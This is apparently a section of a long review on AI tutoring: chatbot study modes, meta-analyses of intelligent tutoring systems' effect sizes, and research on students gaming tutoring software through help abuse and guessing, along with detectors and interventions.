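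Students took the course's three exams without the chatbot. Lee and colleagues first predicted each student's exam score from earlier results and the kinds of messages the student had sent. These predictors accounted for 12% to 30% of the variation in scores. Adding the average level of help each student had received explained only one or two percentage points more, and none of the three improvements was statistically significant. More help was associated with slightly higher scores on the first two exams and slightly lower scores on the third.

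This is weak evidence that the level of help doesn't matter. Nearly every student got a great deal of help, so students differed little in how much they got, and no comparison included more than 173 students. The first prediction also already included the kinds of messages students sent, so if students who asked for finished code learned less, part of that effect would have been counted before the level of help was added. The course had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the exam results cannot show whether the chatbot helped or harmed the class as a whole.

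Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, also found that plain chatbots tend to answer directly. They rated replies from 1 to 5 by how much they guided students instead of telling them. Two chatbots without teaching instructions averaged 1.7 and 1.4. One was the chatbot in Lee and colleagues' course, so only the other, with 82 conversations about mathematics, is new evidence.

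Both results come from particular models and courses. Newer models can solve much harder assignments, so the 55% figure may not hold for other chatbots. The general cause is likely to persist, though, because developers train language models to be helpful, and the obvious way to help someone who asks for an answer is to give it.

### Study modes

Chatbot makers have responded with modes that hold back the answer. OpenAI added study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025. *Introducing study mode* (OpenAI, 2025) describes guiding questions, hints, quizzes and explanations at the student's level. OpenAI built the mode by giving its existing model written instructions, and warned that this would cause some inconsistent behaviour and mistakes. It planned to train the tutoring behaviour into its main models later.

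A student who asks ChatGPT's study mode for the answer gets a reminder that working it out is a better way to learn, according to Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025). The student can switch the mode off mid-conversation and ask again.

Anthropic's Claude has a similar Learning mode, which the company offered first to universities and then to everyone. Students have to turn it on by choosing Learning from a menu of styles, where the default is Normal, according to a University of Pittsburgh guide. They can turn it off at any time, as Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs* reports. Even with the mode on, Claude can give direct help with flashcards, formula sheets or practice problems when a student explicitly asks, according to Northeastern University's *Using Claude Learning Mode to Study*. This exception is sensible because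 writing out flashcards is seldom the part of studying that teaches most.

Students turn on Google's equivalent, Guided Learning, with a switch in the text box, as Engadget's *Gemini's new Guided Learning mode can quiz students* reports. All three modes therefore depend on the student choosing guidance over an answer when the answer is most tempting.

Students could still avoid doing a step even in a mode they can't switch off. In a Cognitive Tutor, the software accepts only a line that matches its rules. In a chat, the student can ignore the guiding question and type something else. Neagu and colleagues point out that this has no social consequences for the student, because no person is there to find them rude or incapable. In one conversation they examined, a tutor instructed to guide kept giving hints until the student demanded the answer, and then supplied it.

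Neagu and colleagues don't think that every student who does this is avoiding work. Someone who has spent hours on a problem may need a direct answer, and another guiding question would only frustrate them. The assistance dilemma applies to study modes as much as to older software, but a Cognitive Tutor has a record of the student's earlier steps, while a chatbot often has only the current conversation.

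Two products from 2026 go further than a switch. In June, *Supporting students with connected AI tools for more personalized learning* (Kirtikar and Walport, 2026) announced study notebooks for Google's Gemini. A student takes a diagnostic quiz, and Gemini plans a series of short lessons, which it adjusts based on later quiz results. Google also said teachers would soon be able to assign a notebook based on their own class materials and see where students needed help.

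The notebooks restore part of the outer loop, since they use a student's results to choose what comes next. But Kirtikar and Walport mention no score that a student must reach before moving on. The quizzes, like knowledge tracing, also can't accurately measure what a student knows if the student copies the answers.

OpenAI changed who gets the learning features. In August, it announced a version of ChatGPT for learning and critical thinking, with added safety protections, in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. OpenAI automatically places users in this version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or its system estimates they are under 18. By October, it had added flashcards and quizzes, according to *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*.

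Automatic placement in a study mode should reach many teenagers who would never look for one. But it depends on the user's age and doesn't require the user to master anything. It doesn't help university students like those in Lee and colleagues' course.

### Where a language model has the advantage

A tutoring system can respond only to what its designers prepared for. VanLehn notes that students can ask a typical system for help with a step, but they can't ask it other questions or change the subject. A student who wonders why subtracting 5 from both sides keeps the equation true may get no answer beyond the prepared hints. A chatbot can answer, and if the student doesn't follow the explanation, it can try again with a drawing of a balance or an example about money.

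The same limit affects correct work, because model tracing accepts only steps that match its rules. A student might begin 3x + 5 = 20 by dividing everything by 3, which gives x + 5/3 = 20/3. This step is clumsy but correct, and the software will reject it if the designers wrote no rule for it. A language model can confirm that the step is correct and mention that subtracting first avoids the fractions. It can also read a student's written explanation of an idea and help with a history essay, where nobody could write down every acceptable next step in advance.

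How useful this freedom is depends partly on whether students use it, and with human tutors they mostly don't. VanLehn cites an analysis of 28 hours of typed tutoring in which medical students took the initiative only 146 times. Excluding simple checks, such as asking whether a statement was right, they asked about 3.3 real questions per hour. Another study, of high school and undergraduate students, found 7.7 per hour.

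Students may be more willing to ask a chatbot questions, since no human tutor is there to notice what they don't know. The students in Lee and colleagues' study often asked about concepts. But their chats are hard to compare with human tutoring, because a student has to type something to start a chat, while a human tutor normally leads the session.

Even when students and tutors do talk, the conversation may add less than expected. In experiments that VanLehn et al. published in 2007, students wrote short explanations of physics questions, such as whether the earth exerts a force on the sun. Some then discussed the gaps in their explanations by text with a human tutor, and others with one of two conversational programs. A fourth group used a much simpler program that only displayed a prepared text about whatever was missing or wrong. According to LearnLab's summary, all four groups learned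 about equally well and scored about one SD higher than students who only read a textbook. The conversational programs were far more limited than current language models, but the human tutors were not, and their students did no better than those who read the prepared texts.

The human tutors did have an advantage in one later experiment, in which students who had never taken college physics worked with materials meant for students who had. The texts were too difficult for these beginners, and a human tutor could explain them in simpler terms. The advantage disappeared when the researchers rewrote the materials for beginners. A language model is probably most useful to students who, like these beginners, find the textbook and the prepared hints too hard, as long as they then try the next problem themselves.

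## How much intelligent tutoring systems raised test scores

Reviewers who pooled the trials of intelligent tutoring systems have reported average effects from about zero to three-quarters of a standard deviation. Much of the variation depends on who wrote the final test and what the comparison group did while other students used the software.

### What the reviews found

In his 2011 review, VanLehn grouped tutoring by how closely it follows the student's work. Answer-based software checks only the final answer, while step-based software, such as Cognitive Tutor, checks each line. Substep-based software also discusses the reasoning behind a line, usually in a typed conversation. VanLehn compared all three, and human tutors, with "no tutoring", which meant teaching the same content without a tutor, according to the review's abstract as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How good are computers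 as tutors?* (2013).

| Type of tutoring | Comparisons with no tutoring | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-based software | 165 | 0.31 |
| Step-based software | 28 | 0.76 |
| Substep-based software | 26 | 0.40 |
| Human tutors | 10 | 0.79 |

In the table, step-based software has more than twice the effect of answer-based software, but the rows come from different experiments, with different students, subjects and tests, so checking each step may not explain all of the difference. Only two experiments in the review compared the two kinds of software directly. Step-based software was ahead by 0.40 on average, close to the gap in the table, but the difference was statistically reliable in only one. Ten experiments compared human tutors with step-based software directly, and the humans were ahead by 0.21.

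Ma, Adesope, Nesbit and Liu reviewed a broader set of studies in 2014. They found an average effect size of 0.43 across 107 findings from 73 reports, according to Kulik and Fletcher's 2016 review.

Kulik and Fletcher started with about 550 candidate reports and kept 50. Most of the others were not controlled studies. To be included, a study needed a comparison group that got conventional teaching and had pretest scores within half a standard deviation of the tutored group's. Students had to use the software for at least 30 minutes, and the final test could not reuse questions from the teaching materials. The median effect was 0.66 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 75th. Students who used a tutoring system scored higher than the comparison group in 46 of the 50 evaluations.

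The review also left out results from trials in which the software or the programme broke down. That makes sense for judging what a working system can do, but a school buying one also has to allow for the chance that it will break down.

Two of the 50 evaluations reached Bloom's two sigmas. They tested the Digital Tutor, which trained US Navy personnel as information systems technicians, and found effects of 1.97 and 3.18. In the second evaluation, the tutored group also finished in 16 weeks, while the classroom course took 35. The two evaluations had only 64 participants in total, and Fletcher himself ran both. Months of technical training for adults are also very different from two algebra lessons a week.

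Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper found much less favourable results for school mathematics. Across 31 samples comparing tutoring software with regular classes, the average effect was 0.05 or 0.09, depending on the statistical method. In the 17 samples for which they could adjust for differences such as earlier test scores, the average was 0.01.

### The test

In Kulik and Fletcher's review, the 38 evaluations that used local tests, which teachers or researchers write to fit the course, had an average effect of 0.73. The nine that used standardized tests averaged 0.13, and the three that used both averaged 0.45. The type of test was more strongly related to the results than any other feature of the studies.

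Other differences between the studies could still account for part of this gap. Seven of the nine evaluations with standardized tests were of Cognitive Tutor in school mathematics, and most of them were large. The studies with local tests were usually smaller, and many took place in colleges.

Studies that gave the same students both researcher-written and standardized tests allow a direct comparison. Koedinger and colleagues evaluated an early version of Cognitive Tutor in Pittsburgh high schools in 1993–94 and found an effect of 0.99 standard deviations on their own problem-solving tests and 0.36 on standardized tests. A later evaluation by Corbett with seventh graders found 0.71 on researcher-written tests and 0.18 on standardized ones.

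The choice of test also explains why Cognitive Tutor has a mixed reputation. Early reviews found effects of around one standard deviation and relied entirely on local tests, while later reviews that found little or no effect relied entirely on standardized tests. Kulik and Fletcher put the program's median effect at 0.86 standard deviations on local tests and 0.16 on standardized tests.

A local test may exaggerate the software's effect, particularly if the developers wrote it. A standardized test is harder to slant in the software's favor, but multiple-choice questions may not measure skills such as setting up a problem. Kulik and Fletcher sensibly recommend using both, but few evaluations have.

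An effect of 0.13 is slightly better than usual for education programmes evaluated with standardized tests. The median effect in 747 randomized trials of such programmes was 0.10. Benchmarks from 2020, based on those trials, count effects below 0.05 as small, those from 0.05 up to 0.20 as medium, and those of 0.20 or more as large. Kulik and Fletcher use an older convention, in which 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, so 0.13 is too low to count even as small. That convention goes back to the 1960s and a handful of psychology experiments, mostly on undergraduates. The newer benchmarks don't apply to the 0.73 on local tests, where large effects are much easier to get.

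Tutoring systems probably come close to human tutors without quite matching them. Kulik and Fletcher conclude that the systems have overtaken human tutors, because the systems' median of 0.66 is higher than the 0.40 typical of human tutoring. But when Olney and colleagues compare results on the same kinds of test, human tutors do better. The human tutors in Cohen, Kulik and Kulik's review averaged 0.84 on researchers' own tests and 0.27 on standardized tests, compared with 0.73 and 0.13 for tutoring systems. VanLehn's direct comparisons also slightly favour human tutors.

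### The comparison group

Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper's later review of 35 evaluations in colleges, which Kulik and Fletcher summarise, shows how much the comparison group matters:

| What the comparison group got | Average effect of the tutoring system |
|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.86 |
| Conventional teaching | 0.37 |
| A human tutor | −0.25 |

The first number is the most favorable to tutoring systems and the last is the least favorable, though both are accurate. The middle one is the most useful for a school deciding whether to replace some of its lessons with software.

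Kulik and Fletcher separately examined six reports in which the comparison students studied material from the tutoring system itself. Some read its explanations as ordinary text, and others watched recordings of other students' sessions. In these reports, the median advantage of using the tutor fell to 0.24. All six tested software that discusses reasoning in conversation. VanLehn included studies like these in his average for substep-based tutoring, which may be why it was only 0.40. When Kulik and Fletcher looked only at studies that compared the software with conventional teaching, step-based and substep-based software did about equally well, at 0.60 and 0.63.

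Part of the advantage over an ordinary class therefore seems to come from good explanations, which students can also learn from by reading. This is somewhat encouraging for chatbots, but the students in these studies read explanations that experts had prepared for particular problems, and they couldn't ask for the solution to their homework.

### Length, size and what counts as an ITS

Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper found an average effect size of about 0.25 in studies that lasted less than a school year, and almost exactly zero in longer ones. The effect may be larger in short studies because the software is new to students, or because researchers closely monitor how the class uses it.

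Smaller studies reported larger effects too. In Kulik and Fletcher's review, the average effect was 0.78 in studies with up to 80 participants and 0.30 in those with more than 250. In the 0.66 figure, a study of 24 people has the same weight as one of nearly 10,000. When they gave more weight to the larger studies, the average effect was about 0.50.

Some disappointing results may never have reached a journal. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper found an average effect size of nearly 0.3 in journal articles, but about zero in dissertations, government reports and other unpublished or less formal work.

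Kulik and Fletcher attribute part of the disagreement over school mathematics to the other review's broad definition of an intelligent tutoring system, which included several programs that check only final answers. They also object that some of the review's comparison groups got no instruction. The broad definition may explain the review's lower average, but the uninstructed comparison groups probably can't, since software normally looks better compared with no teaching than with a class.

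The two reviews differ less on standardized tests of school mathematics than in their headline numbers. Kulik and Fletcher found an average of 0.10 on these tests, and Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper found 0.02 or 0.03. The reviews are far apart only on tests written for the course, where Kulik and Fletcher's average was 0.72 and Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper's was 0.10 to 0.13.

Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper also found that low achievers did worse with tutoring software than in regular classes. This finding rests on only two or three studies, and in one of them the tutored students had started well behind. Even so, it suggests that an average gain may not reach the students who most need help.

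### The Cognitive Tutor algebra trial

The largest of Kulik and Fletcher's 50 evaluations, a trial of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I led by John Pane of RAND, is also the best guide to what a tutoring system does in ordinary schools. The Institute of Education Sciences, which funded the trial, reports in *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale* that 54 high schools and 68 middle schools took part. The researchers randomly assigned each school either to adopt the Cognitive Tutor course or to keep its existing algebra course.

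Teachers in the Cognitive Tutor schools got three days of training before the school year and one more during it, when trainers watched their classes and gave advice, according to What Works Clearinghouse's *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale* (2026). The comparison schools used courses from ordinary textbook publishers.

Students took a standardized algebra test before and after the course. Each school stayed in the trial for two years, with a new group of students each year, so the second-year results are for students in their first year with the software.

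In the first year, test scores did not differ significantly between schools with Cognitive Tutor and schools without it. Kulik and Fletcher give the effect as −0.06 standard deviations. In the second year, the high schools with Cognitive Tutor were ahead by about 0.20 standard deviations, which the Institute of Education Sciences equates to moving a student from the 50th percentile to the 58th. The middle schools with Cognitive Tutor had a similar lead, but it was not statistically significant, possibly because the middle schools had fewer students.

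For the second year, the Clearinghouse reports average scores of 0.08 for the Cognitive Tutor group and −0.08 for the comparison group, but doesn't count the difference as statistically significant. The evidence that the course worked is therefore weaker than the 0.20 alone suggests.

The gain of 0.20, if real, just counts as large by the 2020 benchmarks. The median effect in trials with more than 2,000 students was only 0.03. Human tutoring programmes that serve hundreds of students also achieve about 0.20.

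In an earlier large trial of Cognitive Tutor's geometry course, Pane and other colleagues found that students who used the software scored 0.19 standard deviations lower than students who didn't. The trial included 699 students in eight high schools in Baltimore County, Maryland.

Kulik and Fletcher suggest that the algebra results improved because teachers were using the course for the second time. They describe a small geometry study from 1992 in which the same software had an effect size of 0.96 with an experienced teacher and −0.23 with two newcomers. The experienced teacher walked around the room, helping students who were stuck and giving others harder questions. The newcomers let the software replace them and marked papers while the students worked.

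This explanation is plausible, but the geometry study had only three teachers and 31 students. In the algebra trial, teacher experience was not randomly assigned, and the difference between the two years may be partly due to chance or to the change in students.

*Mastery Learning in Practice* (Israni, Sales and Pane, 2018) found from the software's records that students often moved on from a section without showing that they had mastered it, which was not what the course's designers intended. The trial therefore measured the course as schools actually used it. A version that enforced mastery more strictly might have done better, but the trial didn't test one.

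### A computer tutor and human tutors in one biology course

Olney and colleagues' biology trial used a computer tutor called Guru, which held a typed conversation with the student about each topic. After an interactive lecture, Guru asked the student for a summary and then went back over whatever the student had left out. It kept asking about a concept until the student showed some understanding of it. Although the trial was published in 2025, the students used Guru in 2011, long before current chatbots.

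Each week's session covered a topic the biology teacher had taught the week before. The researchers also tested students on topics covered only in class. The table shows the average share of questions students answered correctly.

| How students studied the topic | Before the session | Straight after | One to two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class and computer tutor | 41% | 64% | 55% |
| Class and human tutor | 43% | 63% | 56% |
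| Class only | 44% | 49% | 40% |

From the first test to the second, the effect was 0.71 for the computer tutor and 0.66 for the human tutors. By the delayed test, the effects had shrunk to 0.36 and 0.39, respectively. These figures measure students' improvement over their own starting point, so they are not comparable to effects that measure a lead over another group.

Measured against the class-only topics, the computer tutor's effect was 0.50 straight after the session and 0.45 later. The human tutors' effect was 0.44 straight after and 0.47 later. Students forgot some of what they had learned from both kinds of tutor, but their scores on the class-only topics also fell, so the advantage of tutoring lasted.

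Some of that advantage may still come from the extra study time, and students might have already seen half the questions on the delayed test. Guru and the human tutors did not differ significantly, but with 34 students from one school, a modest difference could easily have gone unnoticed. The human tutors also worked with small groups, while each student used Guru alone.

### The conditions behind the gains

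Students in these studies used tutoring systems under fairly specific conditions. Few experiments changed only one condition at a time, so the evidence is much better for some conditions than for others.

1. The software checked each step against a correct model of the subject. The two experiments that compared this directly with checking only the answer give it some support, and VanLehn's wider averages point the same way. The need for the model to be correct is mostly an inference. Andes, the physics tutor, had an effect of 0.21 in its first year and 0.57 in later years, after its developers had fixed many bugs, but they had also added more problems.

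2. The software rationed its help. None of these reviews isolates the effect of rationing, so its importance is an inference from research on how tutors help. The students who simply read a system's explanations did fairly well, which suggests that rationing is not the whole story.

3. Progress depended on the student's own correct work. The mastery classes in Anania's and Burke's experiments support this, although those students also got extra time and corrections, and they learned from teachers. That the same rule accounts for gains from software is an inference, and the algebra trial found its second-year gain even though many students moved on early.

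4. Students used the software at set times, with a teacher or researcher in the room. The 1992 geometry study and the second year of the algebra trial both suggest that an experienced teacher makes a difference. Neither assigned teachers at random, so this too is an inference, though a fairly strong one given how differently the geometry teachers behaved.

5. Students had no other easy source of answers. They could copy from a neighbour, but the newest of Kulik and Fletcher's 50 evaluations dates from 2013, nine years before ChatGPT. The importance of this condition is entirely an inference, because none of these trials could compare students who had a chatbot within reach with students who did not.

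## How students game tutoring systems, and what it costs them

Some students get through a tutoring lesson by exploiting the software's hints and feedback instead of working out the material. Researchers call this gaming the system, and it is almost as old as educational software. Ryan Baker's *Gaming the System* dates the first report to 1973, when students practised at teletype machines. A high-school student later called it "sleazing". Baker held a contest to find a politer word, which the computer scientist Desney Tan won.

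Gaming takes two main forms. In help abuse, a student asks for hints in quick succession until the software gives the answer. For 3x + 5 = 20, the student clicks past the first two hints and types 3x = 15 from the last, or bottom-out, hint. In systematic guessing, the student enters 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, or clicks every box in a multiple-choice question, until the software accepts an answer. Both rely on features that designers added to help students learn.

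### Watching students in class

In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004) studied 70 students aged about 12 to 14 as they used a Cognitive Tutor lesson on scatterplots over two class periods. Students had to choose suitable variables, pick a scale for each axis and plot the points. They took a test before and after the lesson.

Two observers, working in separate classes, watched one student at a time for 20 seconds each, in a fixed order. They used peripheral vision and appeared to look at someone else so that students would not change their behaviour. They made 563 observations, about eight per student.

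The students spent 82% of the time working or talking about the work, 11% chatting about other things and only 3% gaming. The observers saw 24% of students gaming at least once. They must have missed others, because a student who gamed a tenth of the time would have a 43% chance of not gaming during any of eight observations.

The table shows how closely each measure was related to scores on the final test. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

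| Measure | Correlation with final test score |
|---|---|
| Gaming the system | −0.38 |
| End-of-course test (general achievement) | 0.36 |
| Score on the test before the lesson | 0.32 |
| Chatting about other things | −0.19 |
| Inactivity | −0.08 |
| Other solitary off-task behaviour | −0.08 |

Gaming predicted the final score about as well as prior knowledge did. Students spent nearly four times as much of the lesson chatting off task as gaming, but chatting's correlation with the score was half as strong and not statistically significant. Lost time therefore cannot be the main reason gamers did badly.

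Gamers also knew less to begin with. The eight heaviest gamers averaged 8% on the test before the lesson and 44% on the test after it, while students whom the observers never saw gaming averaged 49% and 78%. It is fairer to compare the heavy gamers with the 24 non-gamers who started about as low. Those students' average rose from 7% to 68%, finishing 24 percentage points above that of the heavy gamers.

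With only eight heavy gamers, that gap could be due to chance. The evidence from the wider group is stronger, since the correlation between gaming and the final score was still −0.34 after the researchers controlled for prior knowledge and general achievement.

### Finding gaming in the logs

An observer can watch only one student at a time, but tutoring software records and timestamps every answer and hint request. The simplest way to find gaming in these logs is to read them. In *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols*, Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2026) divided the logs of a chemistry tutor into clips of eight actions, and two researchers judged whether each clip showed gaming.

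Detectors automate this judgement. In *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection*, Huang, Dang and colleagues used a detector with 13 rules, which earlier researchers had based on how experts read the logs. One rule matches two similar wrong answers in a row, followed by a third similar answer, right or wrong, in the same part of a problem.

Other detectors use machine learning to find the patterns that match classroom observations. In *Do Performance Goals Lead Students to Game the System?*, Baker, Roll and colleagues gave their detector 26 pieces of information about each action. These included how long the student took, how many mistakes and hint requests the student had recently made, and the software's estimate of how likely the student was to know the skill.

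In *Detecting When Students Game The System, Across Tutor Subjects and Classroom Cohorts*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues tried to build a detector that would work for new lessons and new groups of students. This kind of detector lost little accuracy when researchers moved it to another lesson within the Cognitive Tutor family. But Huang and colleagues report that a machine-learned detector did much worse than the 13 rules on software from other companies or laboratories.

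Rules for detecting gaming can be misleading. When Huang and colleagues first applied them to 129 students using an algebra tutor, the rules flagged 18% of actions, but students with more flags had learned no less. This was because of the task format: students triggered the rules far more often when choosing from drop-down menus than when typing an expression. In one version of the course, the menu tasks came last, so stronger students reached more of them and appeared to game the tutor more.

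Huang and colleagues then adjusted for task format, prior knowledge and practice. After the adjustment, gaming had a correlation of −0.18 with learning gains. The same method gave correlations of −0.20 and −0.36 in two later groups of students. These are better evidence, because the researchers had designed the adjustment around the first group.

Estimates of how common gaming is range from about 3% to 40%, partly because researchers count different things. LearnLab's *Help abuse* cites a 2006 study by Vincent Aleven and colleagues, in which 36% of actions in a geometry tutor were help abuse. A student who clicks through several hints in a few seconds adds several actions to that total. Counting each rapid series as one action reduces the figure to 14%.

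| Software | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scatterplot tutor, 2004 study | students seen gaming at least once | 24% |
| Scatterplot tutor, 2004 study | class time spent gaming | 3% |
| Scatterplot tutor, later study | students seen gaming | 33% |
| Geometry tutor | actions that were help abuse | 36%, or 14% with rapid requests grouped |
| Algebra tutor, three groups | actions flagged by the 13 rules | 16% to 18% |
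| Chemistry tutor | clips that included gaming | 33% |

Only two of these rows are based on counts of students. A few heavy users could account for much of the 36% for geometry, so it doesn't mean that a third of the class abused help.

### Help avoidance

Other students make the opposite mistake and don't ask for help when they are stuck. *In vivo experiments on whether supporting metacognition in intelligent tutoring systems yields robust learning* describes how Aleven and Koedinger found this in geometry logs in 2000. After several mistakes on a step without seeing a hint, students were more likely to try again than to ask for one. They also rarely opened the software's glossary of theorems. When they did ask for a hint, they continued to the bottom-out hint 82% of the time.

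Education Week (2011) reports that Ido Roll, another Carnegie Mellon researcher, found a similar pattern. After an error, about 25% of students asked for help and 75% tried again. Trying again is often sensible, since a student who has mistyped a number doesn't need a hint. Avoiding help is a problem only when the student doesn't know how to fix the mistake, and the logs can't show that directly.

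The harm from avoiding help is also less certain than the harm from gaming. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which, on steps where students had little prior knowledge, those who avoided help and failed repeatedly learned more than those who asked for help. The hints may have been too hard for beginners to use, or the struggle may have been useful.

### Whether gaming causes the loss

Students chose whether to game, so the 2004 correlations cannot show that gaming made them learn less. A study by Roll and colleagues, described in EdSurge's *When asking for help hurts learning* (2015), reduces this problem by comparing each student's behaviour on different steps. It covered 38 students and more than 6,000 geometry steps on which they had made an error. Help abuse was associated with poorer learning. Fixed differences between weak and strong students can't explain that association, but differences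 between steps might, if students abuse help mainly on the steps they find hardest.

Some students who game the system still learn. After the 2004 study, Baker and other colleagues used machine learning to build a detector that separated gamers who had learned from gamers who hadn't. Classroom observers had seen no difference between the two groups, but their logs differed. In the study with Roll, which had 102 students, the harmful kind of gaming correlated at −0.33 with the final score after adjustment for the first test, while the other kind had no significant correlation. The researchers had trained the detector partly on data from the same students, so this is weaker confirmation than it appears.

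Harmful gaming tended to occur on the hardest steps, which suggests that even a small amount could do much damage by letting students skip the practice they most need. A student who chats with a neighbour loses more time but still has to do the difficult step afterwards.

The mastery rule should replace some of the lost practice, because a Cognitive Tutor credits a skill only when the student gets a step right on the first try. But Baker, Corbett and colleagues point out that the software eventually runs out of new problems and repeats old ones. Teachers also move students on so they don't fall too far behind. A student who keeps gaming the system can therefore reach the next lesson without learning the current one.

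There is also a good reason to click straight to a bottom-out hint. Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008), in *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples*, argued that the hint can serve as a worked example if the student stops to explain it. Using logs from a geometry tutor, they estimated how long each student spent thinking about these hints:

thinking time = (time from hint to answer − typing time) + extra time on the next step

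The estimate of thinking time includes the next step because some students type the answer first and think about it afterwards. Suppose a student typically takes 8 seconds to enter the answer after a bottom-out hint, including 1 second of typing, and then spends 7 seconds on the next step, compared with 5 seconds after a step without such a hint. The estimated thinking time is 9 seconds, made up of the 7 seconds not spent typing the answer and the 2 extra seconds on the next step.

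Among 18 students using the standard tutor, learning gains had a correlation of 0.48 with thinking time and 0.23 with total time on the tutor. Among 19 students using a version that also prompted them to name the theorem behind each answer, the correlation between learning gains and thinking time was 0.41.

These groups are tiny. A correlation of 0.48 among 18 students is compatible with a true value anywhere from almost zero to nearly 0.8. The researchers also didn't make anyone think for longer, so more conscientious students may simply have thought longer and learned more.

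The experiment that produced the logs is better evidence that explaining helps students. Aleven and Koedinger gave both groups the same amount of time. The students who had to name theorems practised half as many ordinary problem steps but did equally well on ordinary problems in the final test. They were also better at giving reasons and at recognising when a problem lacked the information needed to solve it.

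LearnLab says that students who click through hints usually study the last one for some time. A detector that counts only rapid clicks will therefore label some useful study as abuse. Only a student's performance on a similar step without the hint shows whether they learned from it.

### What students think while gaming

Zhang, Kumar and colleagues studied what students think while gaming a tutoring system. Nine undergraduates and one graduate student talked aloud as they solved chemistry problems with a tutoring system. The researchers matched the students' words to 117 clips from the logs, 39 of which showed gaming.

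Students talked more while gaming, averaging 105 words per clip compared with 74 in other clips. The difference was 18% after adjusting for how talkative each student was. They also read or restated the problem, a hint or feedback in 46% of gaming clips and 24% of the others. One student read out a hint about where a number might go and then said, "I'll just put 3204 here."

When gaming, students described a plan less often (in 21% of clips, compared with 27% of the others) and often went straight from reading a hint to entering something. Zhang and colleagues see gaming as a poor form of self-regulated learning, not simply a lack of mental effort. In their view, students who game react to the software's feedback instead of deciding what to do first.

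That interpretation is plausible, but the word counts are weak evidence for it. Reading a hint aloud adds words even if the student pays little attention to it. The difference in planning is also small, at 8 of the 39 gaming clips compared with 21 of the other 78. All the participants were volunteers at university, and a researcher prompted them whenever they fell silent.

Baker gives a reason to doubt that students game the same way in a laboratory as in a classroom. A colleague told him that students in her laboratory stopped gaming when she asked them to. In the classrooms he observed, students typically started again as soon as the teacher walked away.

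### Why students game

In the 2004 observations, the eight heaviest gamers spent 15% of their time on other off-task behaviour, almost the same as the 14% for students who never gamed. This doesn't support the idea that students game because the subject bores them. Baker, Corbett and colleagues suggested two other explanations. Some students might care more about finishing than learning, which psychologists call having performance goals. Others might have concluded from early failures that they were no good at the subject and stopped trying.

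The study with Roll used a questionnaire to test the first idea and found no relation between performance goals and gaming. Students with performance goals worked slightly more slowly and made fewer errors. Anxiety was also unrelated to gaming. Harmful gamers liked computers and the tutor less, but these correlations were only about −0.2.

Huang and colleagues found some support for the second idea. In the redesigned version of their algebra tutor, students who thought they were bad at mathematics gamed more, with correlations from −0.18 to −0.32 across three groups. They found no such relation in the original version. Frustration may also contribute, since harmful gaming is concentrated on hard steps, but neither of these questionnaires measured it.

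Lesson design may matter more than any of these traits. Baker reports in *Choices in LE Space* that differences between lessons generally predict gaming better than differences between students. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which features such as confusing toolbars and abstract hints accounted for up to 56% of the variation in gaming, more than five times as much as student traits such as interest in mathematics did.

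The 56% may be too high. The 2009 study covered 22 algebra lessons, and Baker writes that the researchers had labelled 79 possible differences between lessons. With so many differences and so few lessons, some differences will seem to explain gaming just by chance. The general conclusion is more secure, because Huang and colleagues also found large differences between formats when the same students used menus and text boxes.

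A designer can therefore reduce gaming by making a lesson clearer or by replacing menus with questions that are harder to guess. One advantage over trying to change students' attitudes is that students who game need no special treatment.

### Attempts to stop it

Designers first tried to make gaming harder. Cognitive Tutors have several levels of hints partly because students had overused an earlier feature that gave the answer on demand. Designers later removed the bottom-out hint from some lessons, or made students wait before seeing the next hint. Baker writes in *Closing the Loop* that delays seem to have led students to find new ways of gaming. Delays also slow down students who use the hints properly.

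Baker and his colleagues then built Scooter, an animated character that responded only when a detector found harmful gaming. Scooter looked happy while students worked normally and increasingly displeased as they gamed. If students got an answer by gaming, Scooter gave them extra exercises on the material they had skipped.

In a trial in five middle-school classes, 51 students used the scatterplot tutor with Scooter and 51 used it without, each for 80 minutes. Koedinger and colleagues report that observers saw 18% of the students with Scooter gaming the tutor, compared with 33% of those without, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Students who gamed despite Scooter did so about as often as those who gamed without it.

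The groups did not differ in how much they learned overall. Within the Scooter group, the third of students who received the most extra exercises started behind their classmates and caught up by the final test. In the group without Scooter, students who gamed the system heavily fell further behind. This suggests the exercises helped, but students received them because of their behaviour, not by random assignment. Scooter's angry expressions had no apparent relation to learning, and students who received its interventions generally disliked it.

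Roll, Aleven and others built the Help Tutor to teach students when to ask for help. It compared each student action with a model of good help-seeking and displayed a message when the two differed. A student who rushed might read that "hurrying through these steps may lead to later errors," while one who kept guessing might see advice to ask for a hint.

The first version of the model required students to take their time before every step. The researchers changed this after they found in the logs that students who answered quickly on familiar steps learned a lot. Answering quickly is therefore a sign of gaming only when the student doesn't yet have the skill.

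Two classroom experiments compared the Help Tutor with the standard geometry tutor. The project page for Roll, Aleven and colleagues' *Towards Tutoring Metacognition* lists 60 students in the first and 84 in the second, which also included lessons on help-seeking. Students used help better in some respects while the Help Tutor was giving feedback, but on the first action of a new step, before any feedback, they behaved no differently from the comparison group. Afterwards they could better describe good help-seeking, but they did not seek help better on a paper test, and they learned no more geometry.

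The table includes two other tools that Koedinger and colleagues describe.

| Tool | Effect on gaming or help-seeking | Effect on learning the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Scooter | fewer students gamed, though the evidence is weak | no overall difference |
| Help Tutor | better use of help in some respects | no difference |
| Charts of each student's gaming, shown on screen | less gaming, including in later units | not measured |
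| ProgressTips, which gave study advice between problems | students gamed in different ways, but no less | improved |

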